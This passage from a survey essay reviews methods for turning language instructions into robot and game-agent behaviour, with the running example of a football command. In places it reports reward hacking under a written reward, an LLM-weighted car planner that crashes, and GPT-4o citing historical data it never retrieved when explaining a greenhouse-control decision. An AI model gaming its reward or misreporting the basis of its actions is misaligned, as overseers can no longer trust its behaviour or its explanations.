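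*Language-Guided Terrain-Adaptive Neural MPC for Autonomous Traversal of Articulated Tracked Robots* (Gan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar method for a rescue robot on stairs. The robot's planner completes a cycle within 100 milliseconds, but the robot freezes while the language model handles a new instruction. Over three runs on each of three simulated terrains, a combined penalty for tilting, swinging and impacts was 42% lower than with fixed weights. Most of the gain came from going down stairs, and the fixed weights did slightly better on a single block.

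*CoRAL* (Cicek, Er and Oguz, 2026) describes a system for robot arms that removes the preset list. A language model writes the whole cost function from any quantities the robot can measure, and splits a task into stages with a different cost function for each. If the robot keeps failing, the model reviews the record and rewrites the cost function, or revises its estimate of an object's weight. The planner runs ten times a second and the language model about once a second, so the arm doesn't stop to wait for the model. CoRAL can flip an object by pushing it against a wall, and its success rate on unfamiliar tasks was on average more than 50% higher than the rival systems'.

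The optimiser can also start from a pretrained policy. *Towards Deploying VLA without Fine-Tuning* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2025) does this with vision-language-action models, which are large robot policies that turn camera images and an instruction into movements. The method samples 32 candidate movements from the policy, scores them with a reward that GPT-4o has just written, and improves the best ones over ten rounds. On six real tasks, it raised the average success rate from 31% to 62% without retraining. Each steering step took 2.41 seconds, which is fast enough for clearing a table but too slow for football.

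Language models can also write rewards for training. NVIDIA's Eureka has a language model propose a batch of reward functions, trains an agent on each, and asks the model to improve the best. Cardenoso and Caarls (2025), in *Leveraging LLMs for reward function design in reinforcement learning control tasks*, built on this idea and found that results varied so much that the average candidate failed. Researchers can discard failed candidates before release, but a system that translates a player's instructions during play usually gets one attempt, and the player sees the result.

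### Training towards a convention

Sometimes several ways of playing are equally good, as long as both partners use the same one. In Hanabi, a cooperative card game, players see each other's cards but not their own, and can exchange only a limited number of hints about colour or rank. One pair may agree that a colour hint means "play this card" and a rank hint means "keep it", while another pair does the reverse. Both conventions can win, so the game's score gives an agent no reason to prefer the one its partner expects.

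Hu and Sadigh (2023), in *Language Instructed Reinforcement Learning for Human-AI Coordination*, used a language model to tip the balance. Their method, instructRL, starts from a written instruction, such as to play the cards whose colour the partner has just hinted. For each kind of move by the partner and each possible response, they asked GPT-3.5 whether the agent should respond that way. They converted its answers into probabilities, p_LLM. During training, the agent then favours the action with the highest value of

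Q(s, a) + λ log p_LLM(a | s, instruction)

where Q is the agent's estimate of the future reward and λ sets the influence of the instruction. At λ = 0.25, which Hu and Sadigh used in a simpler game, an action that the language model rates three times as likely as another gains 0.25 × ln 3, or about 0.27 points. This is enough to decide between near equals but not to justify a serious mistake. A language model that plays Hanabi badly can therefore still choose the convention. In a second version, for policies that output probabilities directly, training minimises a loss that includes λ times the divergence between the policy and p_LLM.

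The instruction cost almost nothing in playing strength. When agents played with copies of themselves, the two instructed versions averaged 23.78 and 23.92 points out of 25, against 23.96 for ordinary Q-learning. Ten people then played one game under each of three conditions:

| Agent | Average score | Games lost |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Q-learning | 9.80 | 5 of 10 |
| Instructed, person not told the instruction | 7.80 | 6 of 10 |
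| Instructed, person told the instruction | 18.70 | 1 of 10 |

The instructed agent was a better partner only when the person knew its instruction. Knowing the instruction helped the person anticipate what the agent would do, and this mattered at least as much as the instruction's effect on the agent's behaviour.

The instruction stayed fixed throughout training, and the people who played with the agents could not change it mid-game. Hu and Sadigh also tried adding the language model's preferences to an ordinary agent after training. The agent then did worse with copies of itself and hardly any better with instructed partners, probably because its estimates of future reward were still based on the old convention. A developer could train one agent for each convention and let the player switch between them verbally, but the player would again be limited to a fixed list of options.

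### Inferring the goal from the phrasing

The systems so far commit to one reading of an instruction. An alternative is to consider several possible wishes and ask how likely a person with each wish would be to choose those words. Lin, Fried and colleagues (2022), in *Inferring Rewards from Language in Context*, used Bayes' rule for this:

p(θ | u, M) ∝ p(u | θ, M) · p(θ | M)

Here θ is the person's reward, u is what the person said and M is the situation.

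Suppose a football player wants either to concede fewer chances or to keep possession and slow the game down, and that the two wishes are equally likely beforehand. A player with the first wish says "defend a bit more" with probability 0.6. A player with the second would more often say something like "keep the ball", and says "defend a bit more" with probability only 0.2. The probability of the first wish is then

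(0.5 × 0.6) / (0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.30 / 0.40 = 0.75

The agent can optimise a blend of the two rewards, with three-quarters of the weight on conceding fewer chances. It could also ask the player which one they meant.

Lin and colleagues assume that speakers do two things with their words, which are to get the right action now and to reveal what they care about in general. If a customer says "I'd like the JetBlue flight" and that flight happens to be expensive, the choice alone might suggest a taste for expensive flights. The wording indicates that the airline mattered more. Their formula for the speaker is

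p(u | θ, M) = α · p_action(u | θ, M) + (1 − α) · p_reward(u | θ)

The first term covers words chosen to pick out the best option in view, and the second covers words that describe the preference itself. α is set to 0.5.

To test this, they collected 2,568 messages from a game in which one person described flights to another according to a hidden set of eight preferences. The software had to infer the preferences and then pick the best of three flights in new situations. It was right 59.1% of the time when it used both the descriptions and the actions, 57.8% with the descriptions alone and 52.8% with the actions alone. Random guessing would score 33%, and a program that knew three of the eight preferences perfectly and nothing about the others scored 60.2%. The phrasing carries information, but a few sentences left most of the person's preferences uncertain.

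Good results on recorded language may not carry over to live use. In *Learning Rewards from Linguistic Feedback* (2020), a trained network outperformed a simpler, literal model on a full set of recorded messages, but only matched it when each played live with individual people.

Live football commands would also break two of the assumptions behind Lin and colleagues' method. The first is that a person's reward stays constant over several rounds, whereas "for now" means the wish will soon change. The second is that each sentence is independent evidence. If the player in the example said "defend a bit more" again, the probability of the first wish would rise from 0.75 to 0.90. But the player may be repeating the order because the agent chose the wrong reading the first time, in which case the method would assign a higher probability to the wrong reading.

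### What the written goal leaves out

Even a correct reading can produce a bad reward. Suppose the translator turns "defend a bit more" into a penalty for every shot the opponents take. The agent might then score best by shielding the ball beside a corner flag until the match ends. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) traces such behaviour to Goodhart's law, the principle that an imperfect measure of a goal stops being a good guide once something optimises it hard enough. The optimiser's ability to find movements that no designer listed makes this risk harder to avoid, because some of those movements may be unwanted.

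Some omissions make the agent fail. When Yu and colleagues removed the stage that describes the motion in English, GPT-4 often rewarded an open drawer but not moving the hand to the handle. Other omissions lead to behaviour that works only in simulation. Their planner found manoeuvres too violent for real hardware, so they added a fixed term that penalises fast movement before running it on a real arm. *DrEureka* (2024) describes the same problem in training, where robots often score higher by straining their motors. Selecting reward functions by simulated score therefore tends to favour those without safety terms.

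The Delft car is a more worrying case. Martinez-Baselga and colleagues simulated a merge from a ramp in which the car first had to give way to a vehicle that would not yield. They wrote two descriptions of the situation, the first of which put safety before progress. The second said that the car had already joined the lane, that it should accelerate quickly and that "No immediate collision risk is present." The language model scored speed at 3 and collision risk at 8 for the first description, and at 7 and 5 for the second, so speed counted about 3.7 times as much relative to collision risk under the second. When the researchers used the second scores from the start, before the car had merged, it hit the other vehicle.

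The formula was complete in this case. After scaling, collision risk had the weight that the experts had chosen as the default. The formula also contained a very large penalty, which the language model could not change, for any path with more than a 5% chance of collision. But the penalty only lowers a path's ranking and doesn't rule it out. If the car is already going too fast, every path the planner considers may carry the penalty, and the planner will still choose one. When the researchers used the cautious scores for giving way and switched to the others after the merge, the car completed the manoeuvre safely.

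A constraint is stronger than a penalty because the planner must reject any plan that breaks it. Gan and colleagues constrain their rescue robot's speed and posture, and their software limits how much the language model can change each number at once. But the constraints are only as reliable as the planner's predictions. The language model can also adjust some of the protections, including the speed limits and the limit on how quickly numbers may change, although only within preset ranges.

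Another safeguard is to let the user check the change first. The Delft system describes the new behaviour in plain language and waits for the passenger to approve it. After "I am running super late, be super fast", it described quicker acceleration and sharper turns. The researchers, playing the passenger, replied that there was a lot of traffic, and the system lowered the target speed from 15 to 12 metres per second. This check catches misunderstandings about what the passenger wants but not bad driving, because the language model writes the description before the planner runs. For the dizzy passenger, the description said there would be gentler turns and no sudden acceleration, but the ride was slightly rougher than the normal one. A short simulation of the planned route would be a better preview, though a football player in mid-match has little time to read a description or watch a simulation.

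Designers can't solve the problem just by adding more safety terms. In *LLMs as MDP Designers* (2026), Claude wrote a reward for a simulated humanoid that multiplied forward speed by one score for staying upright and another for facing the right way. If both scores are 0.5, the robot gets only a quarter of the reward for moving. The reward also included large penalties for hopping, crouching and falling, so a robot that had not yet learned to walk had little incentive to try.

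One middle course is to take the numbers from experts at the task. In *From LLM-Generated Specifications to Learned Quadruped Locomotion* (2026), GPT-5.5 and Qwen 3.6 propose only the form of each rule for a walking robot. Recordings of expert movement then determine the thresholds, and the software discards any rule the experts regularly break. The method has so far worked only in simulation. A football version would need recordings of teams whose coach had just told them to defend a bit more.

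## Third view: train the agent to take the words directly

The first two approaches reduce a sentence to ten numbers or a reward formula before the agent acts on it, so any detail that doesn't fit is lost. Tencent's football translator, for example, would have to drop the name from "help Silva at the back". The third approach feeds the sentence itself to the agent's policy. This is called a language-conditioned policy, written π(a | o, ℓ), where a is the action, o is what the agent observes and ℓ is the instruction.

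Supporters argue that the meaning of an instruction depends on the situation in more ways than a designer can list. For instance, Chapman's "Turn left" carried the unstated condition "when it makes sense to". A policy trained on many examples of instructions carried out in different places might learn such conditions without anyone writing them down. It also needs no separate translator, so a new instruction can affect the next decision.

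### How a sentence becomes a movement

Most current work of this kind uses vision-language-action models. *π0.7* (Ai, Amin and colleagues, 2026) describes a recent one from the robotics company Physical Intelligence. The model started as Gemma 3, which has four billion weights and had already learned from text and images. The software splits the instruction into words or parts of words and each camera picture into small patches, then represents every piece as a list of numbers. A mechanism called attention lets each piece draw information from others, so the patches that show a spoon can become linked to the word "spoon". A second, smaller network uses the result to produce the next 50 steps of movement. The robot carries out the first 15 or 25 of these before the network produces a new set. Most of the company's robots take 50 steps a second, so they can respond to a new instruction in under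 a second.

The training examples come mostly from people who operate robot arms by remote control while a computer records the pictures and movements. Somebody then attaches a label, such as "put the carrot in the pot". Training raises the average of

log π(a | o, ℓ)

over all the recorded moments, which means making the operator's movements as probable as possible given the picture and the label. The score depends only on predicting the movements. A policy that can predict them without the label loses nothing by ignoring it.

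### What the labels leave out

*Limited Linguistic Diversity in Embodied AI Datasets* (Wanna, Luhtaru and colleagues, 2026) audited the instruction labels in five widely used collections of robot data. In each collection, fewer than 2% of the instructions were unique. RT-1, a collection of kitchen tasks, has more than 3.7 million labels but only 577 different sentences, built from 49 words. The words include "banana", "drawer" and "near", but none expresses speed, care or degree, and "not" is missing.

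The labels are like this because a team usually picks a task, records it many times and gives every recording the same label. Wanna and colleagues note that many of these collections began as material for imitation, with language as an extra. Manner is also harder to label than outcome. Anyone can see that the carrot ended up in the pot, but deciding whether the arm moved gently takes judgement and some idea of what a rougher movement would look like. There are exceptions, such as "slide the red star into the cube slightly", from a collection of tabletop tasks.

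Better labels might not be enough. *Lost in Reconstruction* (2026) points out that these models mostly use language to specify a goal, and that nobody designed their encoding of movements to preserve the distinctions that words express. The encoding could lose the difference between a push and a nudge, for example.

Words like "more" and "for now" also cause problems. In the standard formulation, which *When Does Language Matter?* (2026) sets out, the policy receives the same instruction at every step. If a football policy receives "defend a bit more" at each step but has no record of how much it was defending before the instruction, it can't determine whether it has already complied. And if instructions never lapse partway through a training example, the policy has nothing from which to learn what "for now" means.

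Ai and colleagues controlled how a robot does a task by adding numbers to the prompt. Each training example can include the length of the whole episode to the nearest 500 steps, a quality score from 1 to 5 and a label for mistakes. When the robot runs, the prompt specifies a short episode, a quality of 5 and no mistakes. This lets the policy learn from clumsy recordings without copying the clumsiness. In a laundry-folding test, adding lower-quality recordings kept improving the policy trained with these labels, but could make a policy without them worse. The numbers closely resemble the named settings of the first approach, and they are coarse. At 50 steps a second, 500 steps is ten seconds, so a request to go slightly faster might not change the number.

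### Steerable Policies

Richer commands don't always require new recordings. A recording labelled "wipe the table with the towel on the left" also shows how to reach for a towel, close a gripper and move left. In *Steerable Vision-Language-Action Policies for Embodied Reasoning and Hierarchical Control*, Chen, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) relabelled existing recordings to train what they call Steerable Policies. Their software tracked the gripper and the objects through each recording. Google's Gemini model then split the recording into stages and described each stage in six styles.

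| Style | Example |
|---|---|
| Task | "Put the carrot in the pot" |
| Subtask | "Reach for the carrot" |
| Small motion | "Move left" |
| Gripper path | Move from one pixel position to another |
| Point | Grasp the object at a given pixel position |
| Combination | Move left from a given position to the carrot |

This turned about 38,000 task labels into nearly two million commands. For each frame of a recording, training replaced the original label with a randomly chosen matching command.

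To test how much control this gave, the researchers had a person watch the robot and change the command as needed, with at least two seconds between changes. The tasks included unfamiliar objects, positions and motions. When the person could use every style, the robot succeeded in nearly 100% of attempts. When the person could use only one style, small motions worked best overall, while points and paths worked best for objects that the policy didn't recognise by name. Every style did better than giving the robot the task label and leaving it alone.

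The near-perfect score depended on both the person and the policy. The person understood the scene, noticed mistakes and chose a style to suit the moment. Chen and colleagues present the result as an upper bound. The score measures only whether the robot finished the task. None of the six styles expresses speed or care, so the test doesn't cover instructions about manner.

One finding supports learning from examples. When told to "move left", the robot moves left towards an object, presumably because the arms in the recordings nearly always moved to reach something. This is the kind of unstated condition that Chapman described, and it usually helps. But someone who just wants the arm out of the way would get the wrong result from a clear instruction. Likewise, if the teams in a set of recorded matches stopped attacking whenever their coach called for defence, a football policy could learn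 that "defend" also means "stop attacking".

Ai and colleagues report similar control on longer jobs. A person could talk π0.7 through loading a sweet potato into an air fryer with instructions such as "pick up the sweet potato" and "open the air fryer", although the robot recordings contained no examples of that task. The company's earlier models did very badly at this because they didn't follow the individual instructions well enough.

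### Policies that ignore the words

The main weakness of this approach is that an instruction can have no effect on what the policy does. *Steering Autoregressive Vision-Language-Action Policies via Action Token Intervention* (Chan and Kao, 2026) tested a robot running π0-FAST, an earlier Physical Intelligence policy, with a blue cube, a green cube and a longer block of each colour placed around a bowl. Each command named one object to put in the bowl. On two commands, one for the green cube and one for the blue rectangular block, the robot picked up the wrong object every time. When the researchers inserted a few movements towards the correct object, the policy finished the job in every trial, which showed that the robot was able to lift the right ones.

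In *When Vision Overrides Language*, Fang, Feng and colleagues (2026) tested three policies on LIBERO, a standard set of simulated robot tasks, without giving them any instructions.

| Policy | Success with instructions | Success without instructions | Without instructions, on tasks that share one scene |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 97.1% | 69.1% | 10.0% |
| π0.5 | 96.9% | 51.7% | 10.2% |
| π0 | 94.2% | 18.5% | 3.4% |

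Two of the policies could complete most of their tasks without instructions, because the scene was enough to identify the task. They failed only where several tasks shared a scene. A high score on a test where the scene identifies the task is therefore weak evidence that a policy uses its instructions.

Fang and colleagues then gave the models new instructions that could be carried out in the familiar scenes. π0.5 carried them out in 13.2% of attempts and performed the scene's old task in 60.9%. For OpenVLA-OFT, the figures were 0.4% and 78.6%.

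The cause lies in the training data. If a picture of a chest of drawers nearly always comes with the label "open the drawer", the policy can predict the operator's movements from the picture alone. *Seeing to Act, Prompting to Specify* (2025) expresses this as an inequality:

I(a; ℓ | v) ≤ H(ℓ | v)

The left side is the amount of information the instruction ℓ adds about the action a once the policy has the picture v. The right side is how uncertain the instruction is, given the picture. An instruction that is easy to predict from the picture therefore can't add much information about the action.

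Suppose that 98 of 100 recordings in a scene show someone opening a drawer and two show someone closing it. The right side is then about 0.14 bits, which is the most that reading the label can improve the policy's predictions per recording, on average. With 50 recordings of each, the limit would be one bit. *APT* (2026) uses the same derivation to argue that training drifts towards policies that ignore the words, since they are simpler and score almost as well. The gap was small in *LangForce* (2026), where a policy trained without instructions succeeded in 44.6% of attempts on 24 simulated tasks, against 47.8% for one trained with them.

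Football recordings could have the same flaw. If coaches mostly call for defence when their team is ahead late in the match, a policy could learn to defend in that situation whether or not it gets the order. Tencent's agent is less likely to learn this because its random training settings don't depend on the score.

A policy can also respond to the words in the wrong way. In *Seeing Is Not Reaching*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested six policies by moving the requested object or asking for a different one. Three went where the scene's usual task would have taken them. The other three, π0, π0-FAST and π0.5, reacted to a new instruction but mostly reached for where the named object had been during training. In π0.5, attention still linked the object's name to its new position, but the arm usually went to the old one.

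The researchers found two routes from words to movement in π0.5. In one, the words affect how the network processes the picture, and the picture then guides the arm. In the other, the words affect the movement directly. In 200 attempts with moved objects, the unmodified policy reached the right object 29 times. Blocking the route through the picture reduced this to zero, while blocking the direct route raised it to 64. So it isn't enough to check that an agent's behaviour changes with the instruction, because π0.5 would pass that check and still reach for the wrong place.

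### Making the words matter

One remedy is to change the training data so that the instruction can no longer be inferred from the picture alone. *CAST* (Glossop, Chen and colleagues, 2025) does this with counterfactual labels, which describe something the robot could have done but didn't. In one recording, a robot drives straight down a walkway. From the picture, Gemini proposes an alternative such as "turn right at the orange table" and a matching simple command such as "turn right". A separate policy that knows only simple commands then generates the movement. The main policy is therefore trained on the same picture with several instructions and a different movement for each, which raises H(ℓ | v) and encourages the policy to use the words.

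The extra labels roughly doubled the success rate, both for a robot driving through buildings and a park and for a robot arm handling objects. For the arm, the gain appeared only when there were other objects on the table. This fits the explanation, since a robot with one object in front of it hardly needs an instruction. Human judges rated only about 70% of the counterfactual labels as correct, and some of the invented movements would probably have ended in a collision. A football developer could get better labels by replaying the same moment in a simulator under several orders and seeing what each one led to.

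Other training methods also weaken the shortcut. *When Listening Becomes Easier* (2026) removes visual clues that reveal the task, while *LA4VLA* (2026) describes a first stage of training on instructions and movements without pictures. Broader data and fuller prompts help too. In Ai and colleagues' recordings, rubbish went into the bin and dishes into a tub, but π0.7 could do the reverse on request, and was much better at this than the company's earlier models. Another reversal, moving food from a microwave to a fridge, was harder and required a second model to generate pictures of the intended result.

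Some repairs leave the policy's weights alone. Fang and colleagues calculate the robot's movement twice, with and without the instruction, and exaggerate the difference:

a = a_without + ω(a_with − a_without)

Setting ω above 1 gives the words more influence. This raised π0.5's success rate on the new instructions from 13.2% to 16.8%, or to 21.7% when a separately trained policy supplied the movement without words.

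Zhang and colleagues object that this method amplifies every effect of the words, including the pull towards an object's old position. Their alternative treats the two routes separately:

v_new = v + k·v_picture − v_direct

Here v is the direction in which the policy is about to adjust its planned movement. The other two terms are the contributions of the two routes, which the software measures by blocking each in turn, and k sets how strongly to boost the route through the picture. On one set of tasks with moved objects, this method raised π0.5's success rate from 16.6% to 40.8%. The policy could evidently follow instructions better than its original behaviour suggested, though it still failed most of the time.

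### Rewriting the words for a frozen policy

Software can also change the instruction and leave the policy as it is. A robot may respond very differently to two sentences that mean the same thing, so searching for wording that works is worthwhile. *Learning What to Say to Your VLA* (Jeong, Swamy and Bajcsy, 2026) treats this search as a reinforcement-learning problem in which the actions are sentences. The state is the camera images, the robot's joint positions and the person's original request. A language model chooses a sentence, the robot's policy acts on it briefly with its weights frozen, and the language model chooses again. The reward is 1 if the robot completes the original request and 0 if it doesn't.

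There are too many possible sentences to try them all, so Jeong and colleagues start with a model's running commentary on videos of the robot at work. They generate 16 variations of each sequence of sentences, test them on the robot, and train the language model on the sequences that improved the results most. In simulation, updating the sentence during the task gave a success rate of 75.0%, compared with 71.3% for rewriting it once at the start.

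Rewriting can also make things worse, so the system rewrites the person's words only when it predicts that this will help, and otherwise passes them on unchanged. The researchers used separate test cases to set a threshold for this prediction, aiming to rewrite in no more than 10% of the cases where rewriting would do harm. In simulation, the rate of harmful rewriting fell from 38.9% to 9.3%. The 10% limit is guaranteed only when new situations resemble those test cases.

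Chen, Liu and colleagues at Zhejiang University built a translator called TGIT for simulated drones (*Speaking the Navigator's Language*, 2026). The drone's policy had learned from instructions full of distances and landmarks, but people tend to say things like "Fly toward the building ahead." On the same 203 flights, the drone got within 20 metres of its target 31.03% of the time with the original instructions and 11.33% with sentences people had written. Since human sentences are expensive to collect, the researchers had a language model shorten the original instructions in a similar style. With these weak instructions, the success rate was 15.27%.

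The training data came from 100 cases in which the drone had succeeded with the original instruction but failed with the weak one. The drone had already flown each route, which suggests that the wording caused the failure. TGIT proposed three rewrites for each case used in training, and the drone flew all three. Training favoured wordings that led to better flights, judged by whether the drone arrived, how direct its path was and how close it finished.

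With TGIT, success on weak instructions rose to 37.93%, higher than with the original instructions. A translator trained only to reproduce the originals reached 29.55%, so a policy doesn't necessarily work best with the wording it learned from. The results also list 32.51% success on the human sentences, although the paper's discussion describes that test as unmeasured.

These flights took place in the environment that TGIT's training cases came from. In environments new to both TGIT and the drone's policy, TGIT raised the success rate on weak instructions from 4.95% to 20.79%. With another drone policy, AirVLN, it produced no successful flights in new environments. Better wording can only help a policy use skills it already has.

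Neither method would transfer easily to "defend a bit more for now". Both learn from whether the robot reached a definite goal, and defending a bit more has no definite goal to reach. TGIT also translates the instruction only once, before take-off, so it can't adjust its wording when the situation changes. The rewrite may also fill in incorrectly what the person left out. If TGIT turns "the building ahead" into a description of the wrong building, the drone may fly there more reliably than it would have with the vague instruction.

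## Fourth view: let a language model choose the actions itself

The fourth approach removes the separate policy that a translator such as TGIT translates instructions for. Supporters argue that if a large language model understands "defend a bit more for now", it should also choose the agent's next action, so that no meaning is lost in translation.

Supporters also point to what these models have already learned. *Profiling a Frontier Agent with EBench* (2026) argues that policies trained on robot recordings generalise only as far as the scale and variety of those recordings allow. General models learn from far larger collections, which include phrases like "a bit" in a great many contexts and would be costly to match with robot data.

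The model can control an agent either by writing a short program that the agent runs or by choosing every movement itself.

### Writing a program

In *Code as Policies*, Liang, Huang and colleagues (2022) at Google took the first route, using Codex, an early OpenAI model for writing code. Their prompt listed functions for finding objects and moving a robot, and gave a few example commands with matching code. Codex then wrote code for a new command, and the robot ran it after a simple safety check.

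Codex turns vague words into numbers when it writes these programs. One example in the prompt moved a bowl "toward the left" by 0.3. When the new command was to move a block "a bit to the right", Codex wrote 0.1. For "do it again but faster", it raised the robot's speed from 0.1 to 0.2. Nobody had defined "a bit" or "faster". Codex picked the amounts from context, which included the 0.3 in the prompt, so a different example might well have led it to choose a different distance for "a bit".

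A program for the football order could look like this. The functions and numbers are illustrative.

```
# defend a bit more for now
line = get_defensive_line()      # metres from own goal
set_defensive_line(line - 4)     # "a bit" became 4 metres
wait_minutes(10)                 # "for now" became 10 minutes
set_defensive_line(line)         # return to the old position
```

The code represents "defend" as the position of the defensive line and sets the baseline for "more" in its first line. A developer can read the code and change the 4 to a 6.

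The program also goes wrong if the player repeats the order before the first one has expired, because two copies then run at once. Suppose the line starts 40 metres from goal and the player repeats the order after five minutes. The first copy moves the line to 36 metres and the second moves it to 32. At ten minutes the first copy restores 40, which cancels the second order halfway through. Five minutes later the second copy restores the 36 it recorded, and the team stays there for the rest of the match. Liang and colleagues kept earlier commands in the prompt, which let the model handle requests such as "undo that", but this would not by itself stop a program that was still running.

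In simulated tabletop tests, the programs completed 80% of multi-step tasks and 62% of spatial tasks when both the instructions and the objects or places were new. CLIPort, a policy trained on 30,000 demonstrations, almost never succeeded at these. On spatial tasks like those in its training, CLIPort completed 97%, compared with 89% for the programs. Liang and colleagues only demonstrated commands like "faster" and "a bit", so their results don't show whether people would have agreed with the numbers the programs used for them.

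The programs could detect or do only what the supplied functions allowed. For instance, no vision model of the time could report whether a path was "bumpy", so a program could not respond to that word. *Beyond NL2Code* (2026) attributes this difficulty to a mismatch between the discrete symbols of code and physical movement, which is continuous and partly random. Some later systems restrict the generated code further. *Code as Agent Harness* (2026) describes one called Code-BT, which converts programs into behaviour trees, the hierarchies of conditions and actions that many games use to control characters.

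### Choosing every movement

In *An Unexpected Robot Policy*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested whether a language model could control a robot without ready-made skills. In September 2026 they ran GPT-6 Astra, a new general-purpose model from OpenAI, on RoboDojo, a set of 42 simulated tabletop tasks for a two-armed robot. They gave the model no robot-specific training and put no trained robot policy between it and the arms.

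At each turn, the model receives three camera images, the positions of the arms and a text record of the attempt so far. It replies with target positions and angles for one or both grippers and briefly explains why it chose them. Simple software rejects targets that are out of reach and uses geometry to convert the rest into joint movements. The next message reports how far each gripper ended up from its target, so the model can correct the error. The model has up to 100 turns per attempt.

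| Controller | Average success |
|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 22.48% |
| DM0.5, the best of 40 public robot policies | 19.34% |
| DeepSeek-Flash | 1.92% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.88% |

Astra's figure comes from 2,100 attempts, 50 per task, and puts it above all 40 public policies. DeepSeek-Flash and GPT-5.5, which are also general language models, used the same software as Astra, so the software alone can't explain Astra's result. DeepSeek-Flash had only ten attempts per task.

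The average conceals very uneven abilities.

| Task | GPT-6 Astra | Best public robot policy |
|---|---|---|
| Stack blocks as a sentence describes | 40% | 2.7% |
| Arrange the largest number | 60% | 4.7% |
| Eight precision tasks, on average | 4% | 20.4% |
| Build a tower | 2% | 78.7% |
| Complete a set of mahjong tiles | 0% | 90% |

Astra never completed the mahjong task, although it picked out the correct tile in one attempt. While building towers, it knocked over the existing blocks as it reached for the next one. It also missed objects moving on a conveyor belt. These are mostly failures of execution, although the cameras and the single movement command may have contributed.

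The comparison was not quite equal, because the three language models received a description of each task and its scoring stages, and nobody reran the public policies with that text. For a task that involved picking up an object, the description included the requirement to lift it at least ten centimetres. This extra information may have contributed to Astra's three-point lead over DM0.5, but GPT-5.5 received it too and still failed almost everywhere.

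Zhang and colleagues stopped their tests on real robots after Astra repeatedly commanded unsafe movements, some of which damaged equipment. Only one of the 33 trials they kept was a full success.

### How far direct control has come

The simulated scores rose within weeks. *Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* (2026) let Astra study recorded demonstrations and write its own notes and helper programs before each task, and allowed it up to ten times the normal number of steps. Astra reached 81.9% on RoboDojo. The extra steps roughly tripled its success rate, because it could often notice a failed grasp and try again. A real robot can't always retry, since a dropped object may break and repeated attempts can overheat a motor.

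Wu, Liao and colleagues (2026) investigated the source of Astra's ability in *Embo-Harness*. Astra succeeded in 20% of attempts when it had to work out joint angles unaided, and in 43.3% when it could use software for the geometry. Sharper camera images raised a later version's success rate from 65% to 83.3%. Astra's strength seems to be judging where the gripper should go, but it still depends on other software to get it there. Direct control therefore still requires some translation, but only a geometric calculation that doesn't have to interpret the sentence.

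Language models usually interpret instructions well. *Frontier LLMs Enter the World of Robotics* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared Astra with GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon. They scored between 86% and 99% for following simple instructions, but only 39% to 47% for general handling of objects, where the leading trained policies scored 63% to 66%. The models also depend on how a person phrases a request. Rewording the instructions without changing their intent lowered every model's score, with Astra falling from 99% to 86% and Opus from 97% to 79%.

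Direct controllers can also keep track of what has already happened, which an instruction like "more" requires. In *Can a Frontier VLM Serve as a Robot Policy for Memory-Dependent Manipulation?* (2026), Astra completed 737 of 800 attempts at tasks that depend on memory, such as counting or repeating a demonstrated pattern. But these controllers can lose track of things nobody mentioned. In the study that reported the 81.9% result, a robot putting away groceries in a simulated flat opened the refrigerator to store milk, then carried fruit to the table and left the door open for nearly eight minutes. Most people would take "put the groceries away" to include closing the door.

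### Asking a controller to do less

These robot tests don't measure whether an agent can do something a bit more or a bit less. Rasheed, Ravik and San (2025), in *Large Language Models for Control*, came closer by having GPT-4o control a heater and a fan to keep the air in a small greenhouse, which held a live plant, at a target temperature. One version worked from the prompt alone, another could search records of earlier runs, and others could try out settings in a model that predicted the temperature.

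The researchers tested two prompts. In the first, they told GPT-4o to match the target temperature exactly. In the second, they put "minimal usage of the fan" ahead of accuracy. Every version used the fan less with the second prompt, without anyone having to rewrite a control formula. The change was small in versions that had already used the fan sparingly. It was larger in the versions with prediction models, but these strayed further from the target temperature when the target fell, because the fan was the main way to cool.

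This is good evidence that a sentence can change a controller's priorities. It is weaker evidence that a sentence can control how much they change, because the second prompt spelled out the new order of priorities and asked for as little fan use as possible. The study didn't include a request to use the fan "a bit less", which would have required GPT-4o to reduce fan use without minimising it.

GPT-4o also explained each decision, but not always reliably. In one case, the target was 2.6 degrees above the current temperature, and a database search that should have supplied past settings never ran. GPT-4o set the heater to 75% and turned on the fan, which cools the air, then cited "historical data" it had not retrieved. In another case, the target was 30°C. The prediction model gave 30.08°C for full heating and 28.93°C for 80% heating, and GPT-4o chose 80% to avoid overshooting. The published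 record of that decision wrongly lists 80% as the setting with the prediction closest to 30°C.

### Speed, cost and control

The most obvious drawback of direct control is that it is slow. In *Systematically Exploring the Capabilities of GPT-6 Astra as Embodied Policies*, the Galbot Team (2026) had Astra direct a simulated walking robot. Thirty seconds of movement took 250 calls to the model, averaging 39.86 seconds each, or about two and three-quarter hours in total. A simulated footballer would take nearly 400 actions in the time of one such call. The delay does the most harm when the scene is moving. The walking simulator paused during each call, but a live match would continue.

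Wu and colleagues tried to remedy this by having the model plan its next move while the current one was still under way, but success fell from 58.3% to 51.7% because Astra struggled to predict where the arm would be when the new command arrived.

Letting the model choose the actions is slow and expensive even when it succeeds. On one set of simulated tasks that Astra completed more than 97% of the time, each attempt took nearly an hour and used about a million tokens (the units of text and image data that a model processes), which the researchers estimated cost roughly a dollar. *Modern LLMs as robot control policies* (Toropov, 2026) reports a cost of about $5 per attempt in a small test by the data company Toloka on a real two-armed robot. At that price, a test programme as large as Sony's 57,000 battles would cost about $285,000.

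Expensive tests make it hard to measure how repeatable the behaviour is. Huang and colleagues ran each model once per case, and Zhang and colleagues used a single random seed, so neither study measured how much results vary between runs. A developer therefore has little basis for promising that "defend a bit more" will have a similar effect in two similar matches.

Unlike Tencent's football agent, a direct controller also has no dial to inspect. It leaves a list of targets and some notes about its reasons. These can help explain a mistake, but the greenhouse example shows that a stated reason may not be the real basis for a decision, and changing a note wouldn't change the next action.

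### Dividing the work

Pairing the language model with a faster policy might recover some of the speed. The study that reached 81.9% on RoboDojo also compared several ways of pairing the model with π0.5, a policy that had trained on RoboDojo tasks. The comparison used no demonstrations or extra steps.

| Who chooses the movements | Success |
|---|---|
| π0.5 alone | 6.91% |
| π0.5, following subgoals from Astra | 5.83% |
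| Astra alone | 15.56% |
| π0.5 proposes four movements at a time, and Astra accepts or corrects them | 25.83% |

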